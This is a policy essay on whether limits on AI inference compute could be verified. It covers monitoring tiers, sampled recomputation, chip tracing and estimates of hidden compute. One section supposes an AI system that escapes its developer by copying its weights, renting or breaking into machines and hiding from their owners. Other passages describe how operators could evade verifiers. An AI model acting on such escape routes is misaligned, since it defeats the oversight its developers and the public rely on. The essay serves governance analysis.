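Suppose ten people each ask a model 100 questions a day and receive answers of 2,000 tokens. That comes to two million tokens a day, which a server with eight H100s can generate in about four minutes at the rate of DeepSeek's service. If the group used 10,000 times as many tokens on one hard question, the server would have to generate 20 million. It could do this in about 40 minutes by making many attempts in parallel, so it could handle about 36 such questions a day.

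No plausible limit on the amount of inference would prevent this. The group would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a model cannot supply by generating text, and governments can intervene there too. The risk from inference depends on whether a sufficiently capable model is available without safeguards, which a verifier cannot determine by counting chips.

### An AI system that keeps itself running

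Another fear is that an AI system could keep itself running without its developer's permission by copying its weights to other machines that it pays for or breaks into. It would need only one active replica at a time. A spare copy of the weights on a disk uses no chips, and a slow system could survive as well as a fast one.

Renting eight H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $480 a day, or about $175,000 a year. By the estimates for exempt sites, such a server can run 170 to 450 agents, so each agent would have to earn between 4 and 12 cents an hour to pay the rent. If the agents earned more, the system could rent more servers and grow.

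Ord describes the same feedback among legitimate companies, which could use the profits from cheap AI labour to buy computing power for more AI labour. Inference scaling weakens this feedback. If an agent needed a hundred times as much inference to do useful work, it would have to earn $4 to $12 an hour, and the first systems with human-level skills may cost more than human workers. A self-sustaining system could avoid renting computers by taking over other people's machines, but it would then have to hide from their owners.

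Whether a current model could manage this for long is less certain than the arithmetic. The system would need to break into computers, which Mythos Preview's results suggest the strongest models can do. It would also have to find paying work, open accounts and recover when somebody shut down a server.

A self-sustaining AI system could run well on scattered machines, provided that each could hold a whole replica. Home computers would suit it less, because few of them can hold a strong model. Enforcing an inference limit would probably reveal the system only after it had grown. Until then, cloud companies that check their customers' identities and payments would have a better chance of noticing it.

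### A million agents

Some uses are dangerous because of their scale. A government with millions of AI workers could plan military operations, write propaganda or run companies to an extent that no rival could match. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run "millions" of copies of it, and that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

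At 340 to 900 agents per sixteen H100s, a million agents would need 18,000 to 47,000 H100s. These would draw roughly 29 to 76 megawatts, so satellites would probably detect them in a single undisguised data centre. The agents could instead be spread across 1,100 to 2,900 exempt sites, although running so many sites would involve a lot of people who might report the project.

Such a workforce would be harder to hide if each agent used more inference. If each needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same chips would support 10,000 agents instead of a million. To run a million, the government would need between 1.8 and 4.7 million H100s, which is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even very rough estimates based on chip sales could be enough to detect that many.

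Some uses of AI could affect millions of people without a workforce of this size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI. Suppose a state had a model read 2,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million citizens and flag suspicious people. Reading takes much less computation per token than writing, so at the speed LMSYS measured for processing prompts, about 360 H100s could do this. They would fit in 23 exempt sites. Investigating the people the model flagged would take far more AI agents, or police officers.

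A workforce is thus the use for which a cap on total inference works best, because its danger grows with its size.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Scher and MIRI worry most about the automation of AI research, and experts disagree about how much computing power it needs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes two camps. One expects AI systems to find better algorithms, which would produce smarter systems that find still better algorithms, until software alone delivers several years of progress in a single year. The other expects this process to slow down, either because new ideas become harder to find or because testing them takes computing power, which developers cannot expand as quickly.

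The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

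The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to hidden projects.

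Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Even if that extrapolation is right for Anthropic, a small secret project could not necessarily do the same. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its AI researchers could test their ideas on very large clusters. We cannot tell from METR's finding how much they would have achieved without those clusters.

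### The case that research needs experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI labour too much credit. Researchers think of ideas and write code, but they need computing power to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

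Under this formula, a company with ten times as much labour but no more computing power would progress only 3.5 times as fast. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace, which is consistent with the formula.

A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more computing power for them. Tadepalli finds that counting this extra computing power separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50 percent. For example, if labour and computing power had grown at the same rate, AI labour would account under the formula for 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent of the total. Tadepalli adds that the conclusion does not depend on this formula.

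The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, whereas Tadepalli is concerned with the experiments that researchers run before a company trains its next model. Better figures would help settle the question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing power, and gives a first snapshot of the company's own allocation.

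The formula also gives a rough idea of what a hidden project could achieve. If agents did all the research, the project would do best to use 55 percent of its chips to run agents and 45 percent to run experiments. A project with a tenth as many chips would then progress a tenth as fast. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. A state that hid 50,000 and used equally good models would progress at about 6 percent of the pace of an equally automated OpenAI, so ten years of its work would equal about seven months of OpenAI's.

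That would be reassuring if the formula held for projects much smaller than the ones it describes, but nobody has shown that it does. A hidden project might also choose its experiments more carefully, or start from research others had published.

Companies with little computing power offer some evidence about how much of it AI development needs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which notes that having less computing power makes it harder to run experiments. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests. Such companies can learn from published research and from other models' answers, so their success shows that following the leaders takes fairly little computing power. It is weaker evidence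 about moving ahead of them, which a secret project would have to do if an agreement had stopped everyone else.

### How large must the experiments be?

Even if research needs experiments, they may not need a visible cluster. Researchers can run many small experiments in separate places, and only the largest require thousands of linked chips. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 1,000 H100s can complete an experiment of 10^24 operations in 12 days. They draw about 1.6 megawatts, so satellites might well miss them. An experiment of 10^26 operations would take about four months on 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 16 megawatts.

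Much therefore depends on whether ideas that work at 10^24 operations also work at 10^26. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt that they always do, since much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training gets larger. A project restricted to small experiments could miss such changes, or see too little benefit to pursue them.

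But the same publication suggests that most software progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would help a scattered project, because models can write, grade and filter data by inference alone. Ord expects this to work best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

### Learning from one's own best answers

Ord's strongest example of progress through inference is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. It started with an untrained neural network. To choose a move, the program ran the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which produced much better moves than running it once. After 25,000 games, the developers trained the network to predict the moves this search had chosen. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated.

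After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It was far stronger than any human player after 40 days and 29 million games. The final network played at a professional level even without searching.

For a language model, each cycle would use a lot of inference and a little training. Suppose a project wanted to improve a model with 30 billion parameters. In each cycle, the model would generate 50 billion tokens of attempted solutions, and the project would train it on the best tenth, or 5 billion tokens. A hundred exempt sites could generate the attempts in three to eight hours. The training would require about 9 × 10^20 operations, which one more exempt site could complete in about 16 hours. The whole project would use about 1,600 H100s in 101 buildings and could finish a cycle every day.

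No one knows whether the cycles would keep improving the model. Ord warns that the gains might stop early, each step might require a larger model, or the method might take years of engineering. It might also work only in subjects such as mathematics, where checking an answer is easy. Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules decide who has won. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory was known to have made the full method work for language models.

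There is stronger evidence that major advances need substantial experiments, but it does not show that those experiments must be visible. A project with a few thousand chips could probably find some improvements, and it could save them until it could use a large cluster. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up of unused discoveries a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a sudden burst of progress once large training runs resumed.

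Forbidden research could also take place on declared chips. Lifland points out that a company under a limit on research computing could do the research with the models it runs for customers and bring the results back in-house. It could also buy the work from another company's models. In both cases the work would look like ordinary customer inference to the verifier, and the chips could be anywhere.

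### Total, speed and co-location

The fifth premise holds for cyberattacks and for help with biological weapons, where a single server may be enough and what is possible depends on the quality of the model. It is weakest for a workforce of millions, which needs many chips, and for AI research that depends on very large experiments. The amounts in the table are rough, and better models will reduce most of them.

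| Use | Total inference | Speed needed | Must the chips sit together? | Model needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cyberattacks | Small for each target | Sometimes days | No | Cheap open-weight models already help |
| Finding a weakness like HAWK's | Up to 40,000 H100-hours | Low, unless there is a deadline | No, agents can exchange text | Near the frontier of early 2026 |
| Help with biological weapons | One server may be enough | Low | No, beyond one replica | Highly capable in biology, without safeguards |
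| A self-sustaining AI system | One replica at first | Low | No, beyond one replica | Able to earn money or take over machines |
| A million agents | 18,000–47,000 H100s running continuously | High in total, ordinary for each agent | No | Depends on the work |
| AI research through inference and small experiments | Perhaps thousands of H100s for months | Higher if rivals are also advancing | Mostly no | Able to do research with little human help |
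| AI research with very large experiments | Tens of thousands of H100s or more | Months for each experiment | Yes for the experiments, no for the agents | Able to do research with little human help |

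## Monitoring the largest providers and tolerating the rest

Some dangerous uses need only one server, so no monitoring scheme will cover every such use, and governments have to decide how much unmonitored inference they can accept. The usual proposal is to check the largest providers strictly, check medium-sized ones lightly and leave the smallest alone. According to the fifth premise of the dispersion argument, such a scheme would miss enough inference to matter.

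### From 100,000 chips to 100

MIRI judges that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 are probably easy too. It is uncertain about sites with 1,000 chips and considers sites with fewer than 100 difficult to find.

An undisguised site with 10,000 H100s draws enough electricity for satellites to detect it reliably, while one with 1,000 draws far too little. A hundred H100s fit in thirteen servers, which could stand in the back room of an office.

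A state could therefore hide 10,000 chips more easily in 100 buildings than in one. If inspectors have a 2 percent chance of finding any particular building in a given year, they have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. Finding one would prove a violation, but the chips in the other 99 would keep running. If the state instead used 625 sites of sixteen chips each, every site would fall below the exemption line in MIRI's draft treaty, and finding one would not prove a violation.

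### Three levels of checking

A tiered scheme could apply its strictest checks to any company that owns or uses more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in total. Counting by company instead of by site would stop a large provider from escaping the checks by spreading its chips across smaller buildings.

Inspectors would work permanently at these companies' data centres. They would check the chips against the manufacturers' serial numbers, read the power meters and pick computing jobs at random to run again. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four ways to verify what AI developers and operators do: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that produces evidence of what it has done, and protection for whistleblowers. The strict tier could use all four, so a company would have to defeat several kinds of evidence at once to cheat.

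The middle tier would contain smaller cloud companies, universities and businesses with their own servers. They would register their chips and report on them every few months, and the cloud companies would also identify their customers. If a front company rented 100 H100s from each of 20 cloud companies, none of the 20 would have much reason to worry. A verifier who combined their reports would see one customer with 2,000 chips, provided the customer had used the same name each time, but would not know what the chips were running.

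For the smallest owners, the verifier would have only sales records, and smuggling shows how incomplete these can be. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, involving university purchases, shipments through South-East Asia and an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smuggled chips do leave traces, however, since Kondi found the three routes in government, trade and company records.

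Tavenner reports growing interest among US policymakers in checking where chips are after they are sold. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has not crossed an ocean, but not which building it is in. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and the verifier then learns only that it has stopped replying.

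### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors cannot learn what a chip is computing by looking at it. In the strict tier they would rely mainly on sampled recomputation, which means running a random sample of the declared work again to see whether the results match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a version that keeps the work itself secret. For the Nairobi tenant's letter, the check would go roughly as follows:

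1. Equipment on the data centre's network records the request going in and the letter coming out. The provider keeps the record and gives the verifier a hash, a short code calculated from it. If the provider later changed even one word, the hash would no longer match.
2. Some time afterwards, the verifier picks a random set of hashes, which happens to include the one for the letter. The provider could not have known in advance which records it would have to produce.
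3. The provider enters the original record into a secure computer system, which checks it against the hash.
4. The system runs the tenant's request again on the declared model and compares the new letter with the recorded one.
5. The system reports the result in a format that both sides have agreed, such as "match" or "no match". The verifier never reads the letter.

If a share *f* of the work is false and the verifier checks *n* pieces, the chance of catching at least one false piece is

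1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the work is false, checking 100 samples will turn up at least one false result 63 percent of the time, and checking 299 will do so 95 percent of the time.

| False share of the work | Equivalent in a data centre with 100,000 H100s | Samples for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 chips | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 chips | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 chips | 2,995 |
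| 0.01% | 10 chips | About 30,000 |

The number of samples needed depends on the false share and very little on how much work the data centre does. Even 30,000 samples would take little compute to rerun. If each is an answer of 1,000 tokens, sixteen H100s could rerun them all in about half an hour at the rate of DeepSeek's service in 2025.

The formula assumes that all jobs are the same size. If an operator put all its forbidden work into one very large job among a million small ones, a verifier who was equally likely to check any job would almost certainly miss it. The verifier should therefore make the chance of checking a job proportional to the computing power it uses.

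The formula also assumes that false work always fails the check and honest work always passes. If hardware faults spoil one honest answer in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three failures even when nobody is cheating, so a false share of 0.1 percent becomes hard to distinguish from hardware faults.

A match also proves only that the declared model produced the recorded answer to the recorded request. If somebody openly asks a permitted model to do forbidden research, the record is accurate and passes the check. To enforce a rule about purposes, the secure system would also have to judge the content of the sampled work, and forbidden research is hard to tell from innocent programming.

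### What the prototypes can do

The technology for these checks is partly ready. Getting two runs to match used to be a problem, because a busy server adds numbers in a different order depending on which requests share the batch, and the rounding errors can change a word in the output. Software that keeps the order constant solves this. The AI company Thinking Machines says it reduces speed by about 5 percent, and DeepSeek describes the slowdown as minimal.

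It is harder to decide who should own the computer that reruns the sample. One owned by the verifier might leak the model or the customers' requests, while one owned by the provider might report false matches. An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about it. In a small experiment with tiny models, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. Random sampling might still make this practical. A provider could prove one token in a billion with 0.1 percent of a data centre's chips, although the proofs may require thousands of times more computation for long conversations.

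Operators could also use declared chips for undeclared work between declared jobs. One defence is to wipe the machines' memory regularly and reload only approved models. When Amodo tested this on a rack of servers, a provable wipe took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out how well these tools would have to work to substantially slow secret training on chips that are supposed to run inference. Meeting any one of three standards would be enough: proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory, memory wipes every few minutes, or re-running that leaves less than 0.01 percent of outgoing traffic for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that had met any of them.

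The third standard would be too loose for a limit on inference, because secret inference needs to send out much less data. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens a day in February 2025. If 0.01 percent of that output carried hidden messages, it would amount to about 17 million tokens a day, or 17,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each. A forbidden research team working inside the data centre could do all its reasoning there and send out only the conclusions.

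*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Shutting them down to limit inference would be much less acceptable, because hospitals, banks and more than a billion people use the models they run.

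### Dean and Larsen's disclosures

Re-running can show whether a record is true, but a verifier also needs records of what the chips were used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI developers log every job on their chips, including the chip type, the hours it ran, who started it and which model it used. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and any AI agents the job started. For customer jobs, it would include the conversation unless the provider has agreed not to keep it.

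AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe a random sample of the projects that it says do not improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest a sample of 30, chosen in proportion to computing power. The sample would include at least one false description 96 percent of the time if a tenth of that work were misdescribed, but only 26 percent of the time if a hundredth were. A reader would still have to recognise the description as false.

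Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method is not robust enough, because limiting a company's research would give it strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could use additional measures to keep the error to about 6 percent even when companies have those reasons. They worry most about companies that get research done on someone else's chips or classify it as something harmless, since both can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

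The estimate assumes that the company keeps honest logs of most of its work, that an auditor can examine them and that false statements carry a real penalty. Dean and Larsen therefore want the reports to be included in financial disclosures or required by law. A company whose own government wanted it to cheat would face no such penalty. Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

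The proposal would also increase inference. In its example, a developer cuts the share of its computing power used to improve AI from 64 percent to about 20 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 percent to 51 percent. For a company of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, that would add more than 500,000 H100-equivalents of customer inference. The disclosures could measure inference for an agreement that limited it, but they were designed for a scheme in which serving customers is the safe use of spare chips.

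### Plan A's search for chips

Disclosures cover only the chips a company admits to having. Lifland points out that almost any limit on AI development needs two kinds of check, one on how companies use the chips auditors can see and one for chips they cannot. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, has the most detailed scheme for the second kind.

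In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and few factories make them. Inspectors at the factories would ensure that the chips went only to licensed customers. The governments would then look for the existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments would trace many of the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. All of these chips would move to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. The plan's forecasters estimate that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

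Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracing from public information to miss about 5 percent. Plan A assumes that both governments would help and that companies would open their records, so tracing could plausibly miss less.

Smuggled chips are the obvious difficulty. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press reports for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of its median estimate of 660,000. If inspectors found only the documented chips, the other 360,000 alone would be more than 1.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Inspectors would have better access than journalists, but a government planning to cheat would choose the least documented chips.

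Plan A's modelling also estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips only a year before the deal. A state that had started five years earlier might have more.

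### Adding up the residual

Besides exempt and hidden chips, the residual includes misreported capacity, which inspectors can see but whose use the operator describes falsely.

At the end of 2025, the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If a search located 98.5 percent of them, about 300,000 would remain hidden. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, so a 6 percent error would let it misstate the use of about 105,000. If the same error applied to all five leading developers, which together used 6.1 million, they could misreport the use of about 370,000. There is no good estimate of exempt capacity, but 1 percent of the world's stock would be about 200,000.

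| Part of the residual | Assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 1.5% of the world's stock | 300,000 |
| Exempt | 1% of the world's stock | 200,000 |
| Misreported | 6% of what five developers use | 370,000 |
| Total | | 870,000 |

The total is a little over 4 percent of the stock, but all the assumptions are uncertain. Only 20,000 chips would stay hidden if the search matched Plan A's most favourable figure, but a million would if it did no better than Koopmanschap and Barten expect from public information. The two main assumptions are also not independent, since Dean and Larsen co-wrote Plan A, according to the AI Futures Project.

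It also matters who has the hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 percent to each country, so that the United States could be confident of knowing where 98.5 percent of China's chips are. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 percent of that is 42,000. If one state held all the world's missing chips, it would have 300,000, about seven times as many. ChinaTalk's 90 percent interval for China's total runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, a range ten times as large as the 300,000 chips that the search is supposed to miss worldwide.

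The calculation leaves out the middle tier. Suppose the strict tier covered all the chips of the five hyperscalers, which owned 71 percent of the world's capacity. The other owners had 5.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 5.3 million after subtracting the hidden and exempt chips. A verifier enforcing a cap on total inference would have a reasonable count of these chips but would know little about what they were running. For a rule about what inference is used for, most of the middle tier would therefore count as part of the residual, which would grow from under a million H100-equivalents to about 6 million. Adding large neoclouds such as CoreWeave to the strict tier would help, but millions of chips would remain outside it.

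### What would fit inside

Any of these amounts would easily be enough for cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Even the most favourable estimate, 20,000 hidden chips, is equivalent to 2,500 servers, and one server may be enough. No realistic improvement in the search would reduce the number of hidden chips enough to rule out these uses.

The 300,000 hidden H100s could also run a large AI workforce of very roughly 6 to 17 million agents, many more than the million that a government might want for military planning or propaganda. The located chips could run about 65 times as many, so a rival would still have the advantage if it were free to use them, but might not if it had accepted a strict limit.

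For AI research, the misreported chips may be more dangerous than the hidden ones, although there could be fewer of them. The owner of 300,000 hidden chips would need at least 300 sites to keep each below 1,000 chips. The agents could work there, but very large experiments could not easily run across so many buildings. The 105,000 chips whose use OpenAI could misstate are already in big data centres with fast links. At half their rated 8-bit speed, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in each two-week reporting period. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, so an error of 6 percent is large enough to contain a major training run. OpenAI would have to disguise a run of that size as permitted work, and a power meter could still pick up the signs of training.

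### Can a slow cheat be tolerated?

The best argument for tolerating some unmonitored computing power is that a project limited to it would be slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's forecasters calculate that a state using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and gain a decisive advantage. The deal only has to last until the participants have learned to build such systems safely, which is projected for around 2040 in the scenario.

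A slow project also gives inspectors more time. If they had a 10 percent chance of exposing it each year, they would have a 65 percent chance within ten years. And if the project succeeded, the people running it would probably want more chips to exploit its success, which would make the project easier to notice.

The estimate of a decade depends on how much computing power everyone else has. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The project therefore has about 0.5 percent of the world's research capacity. The 300,000 chips in the 2025 calculation, however, equal more than a third of what OpenAI then used for research and development. Under Greenblatt's formula, an equally automated project of that size would still progress about a third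 as fast as OpenAI.

Larsen considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal starts when AI is already accelerating its own development, because the cheater then starts with better AI researchers. Plan A's deal begins in 2029, about a year before AI fully automates programming in the scenario. If AI progresses faster than that, the same number of hidden chips will be more dangerous.

The main argument against tolerance is that the same amount of unmonitored computing power can do more each year. Astral Codex Ten warns that training AI systems that now require a city-sized data centre may later take only the equipment of a university laboratory. A deal between rivals would then be impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A treats this as a problem for the coming decades and would limit algorithmic progress to delay it.

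Inference could reach that point sooner. Suppose half of the hidden chips wore out within five years and the owner could not replace them. If better models and software tripled each chip's useful output every year, the surviving chips would by the end of that period do about 120 times as much work as the original stock did at the start.

How much this matters depends on the danger. Declared chips benefit from the same improvements, so a hidden military workforce would stay about as small relative to everyone else's. That may be tolerable if the fear is that a rival will get ahead. But a biological weapon does not become less dangerous because the rest of the world has more computing power, so for uses like that the absolute amount of hidden work matters, and that amount grows every year.

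Strict rules can also enlarge the residual by giving people a reason to move into it. Chip smuggling to China, for example, is a response to US export controls. If resident inspectors slowed the largest providers or made their customers nervous, some of the work would go to companies in the middle tier, and some owners would keep their clusters just small enough to avoid registration. Hidden inference costs more, sometimes several times as much, so ordinary businesses would have little reason to use it, but a government or criminal group that wanted to do something forbidden would have a stronger reason.

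Adding more checks to reduce the residual has drawbacks. Daley argues that the problems of verification make each other worse in AI, because each extra measure of assurance may expose something valuable, while protecting secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. Better analysis can add to the problem, since software that is good at spotting violations in a data centre's records is also good at extracting other information from them.

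### What the test ban left out

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by leaving underground tests out of their treaty. Both countries then moved their testing underground and continued it until the early 1990s.

The treaty was still worth having because underground tests released far less fallout, but it did little to stop either side from developing new weapons. Whether exempting underground tests was acceptable therefore depended on which harm the treaty was supposed to prevent. Similarly, an inference limit that exempted small sites could restrain a workforce of tens of millions of agents while doing almost nothing about a few agents helping to design a pathogen. It would also lack the treaty's main benefit, because work moved from a large provider to a private server is no less harmful there.

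Daley suggests a more modest agreement, in which each side gets warning of what the other is doing and neither accepts a cap. Such an agreement can work fairly well even if it covers only the largest projects, because partial warning is still useful. But Daley adds that a country which expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning. Such a country would also have more to gain from a small hidden project than either side did from a few secret nuclear tests.

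The two governments returned to the issue of underground tests in 1974, when they agreed to ban those above 150 kilotons. A bomb of a given size shook the ground as much in 1974 as it had in 1963, so as seismographs improved, the largest explosion a state could hope to hide became smaller. Inspectors looking for inference will also get better tools, but the number of chips they have to find for any given task will keep falling.
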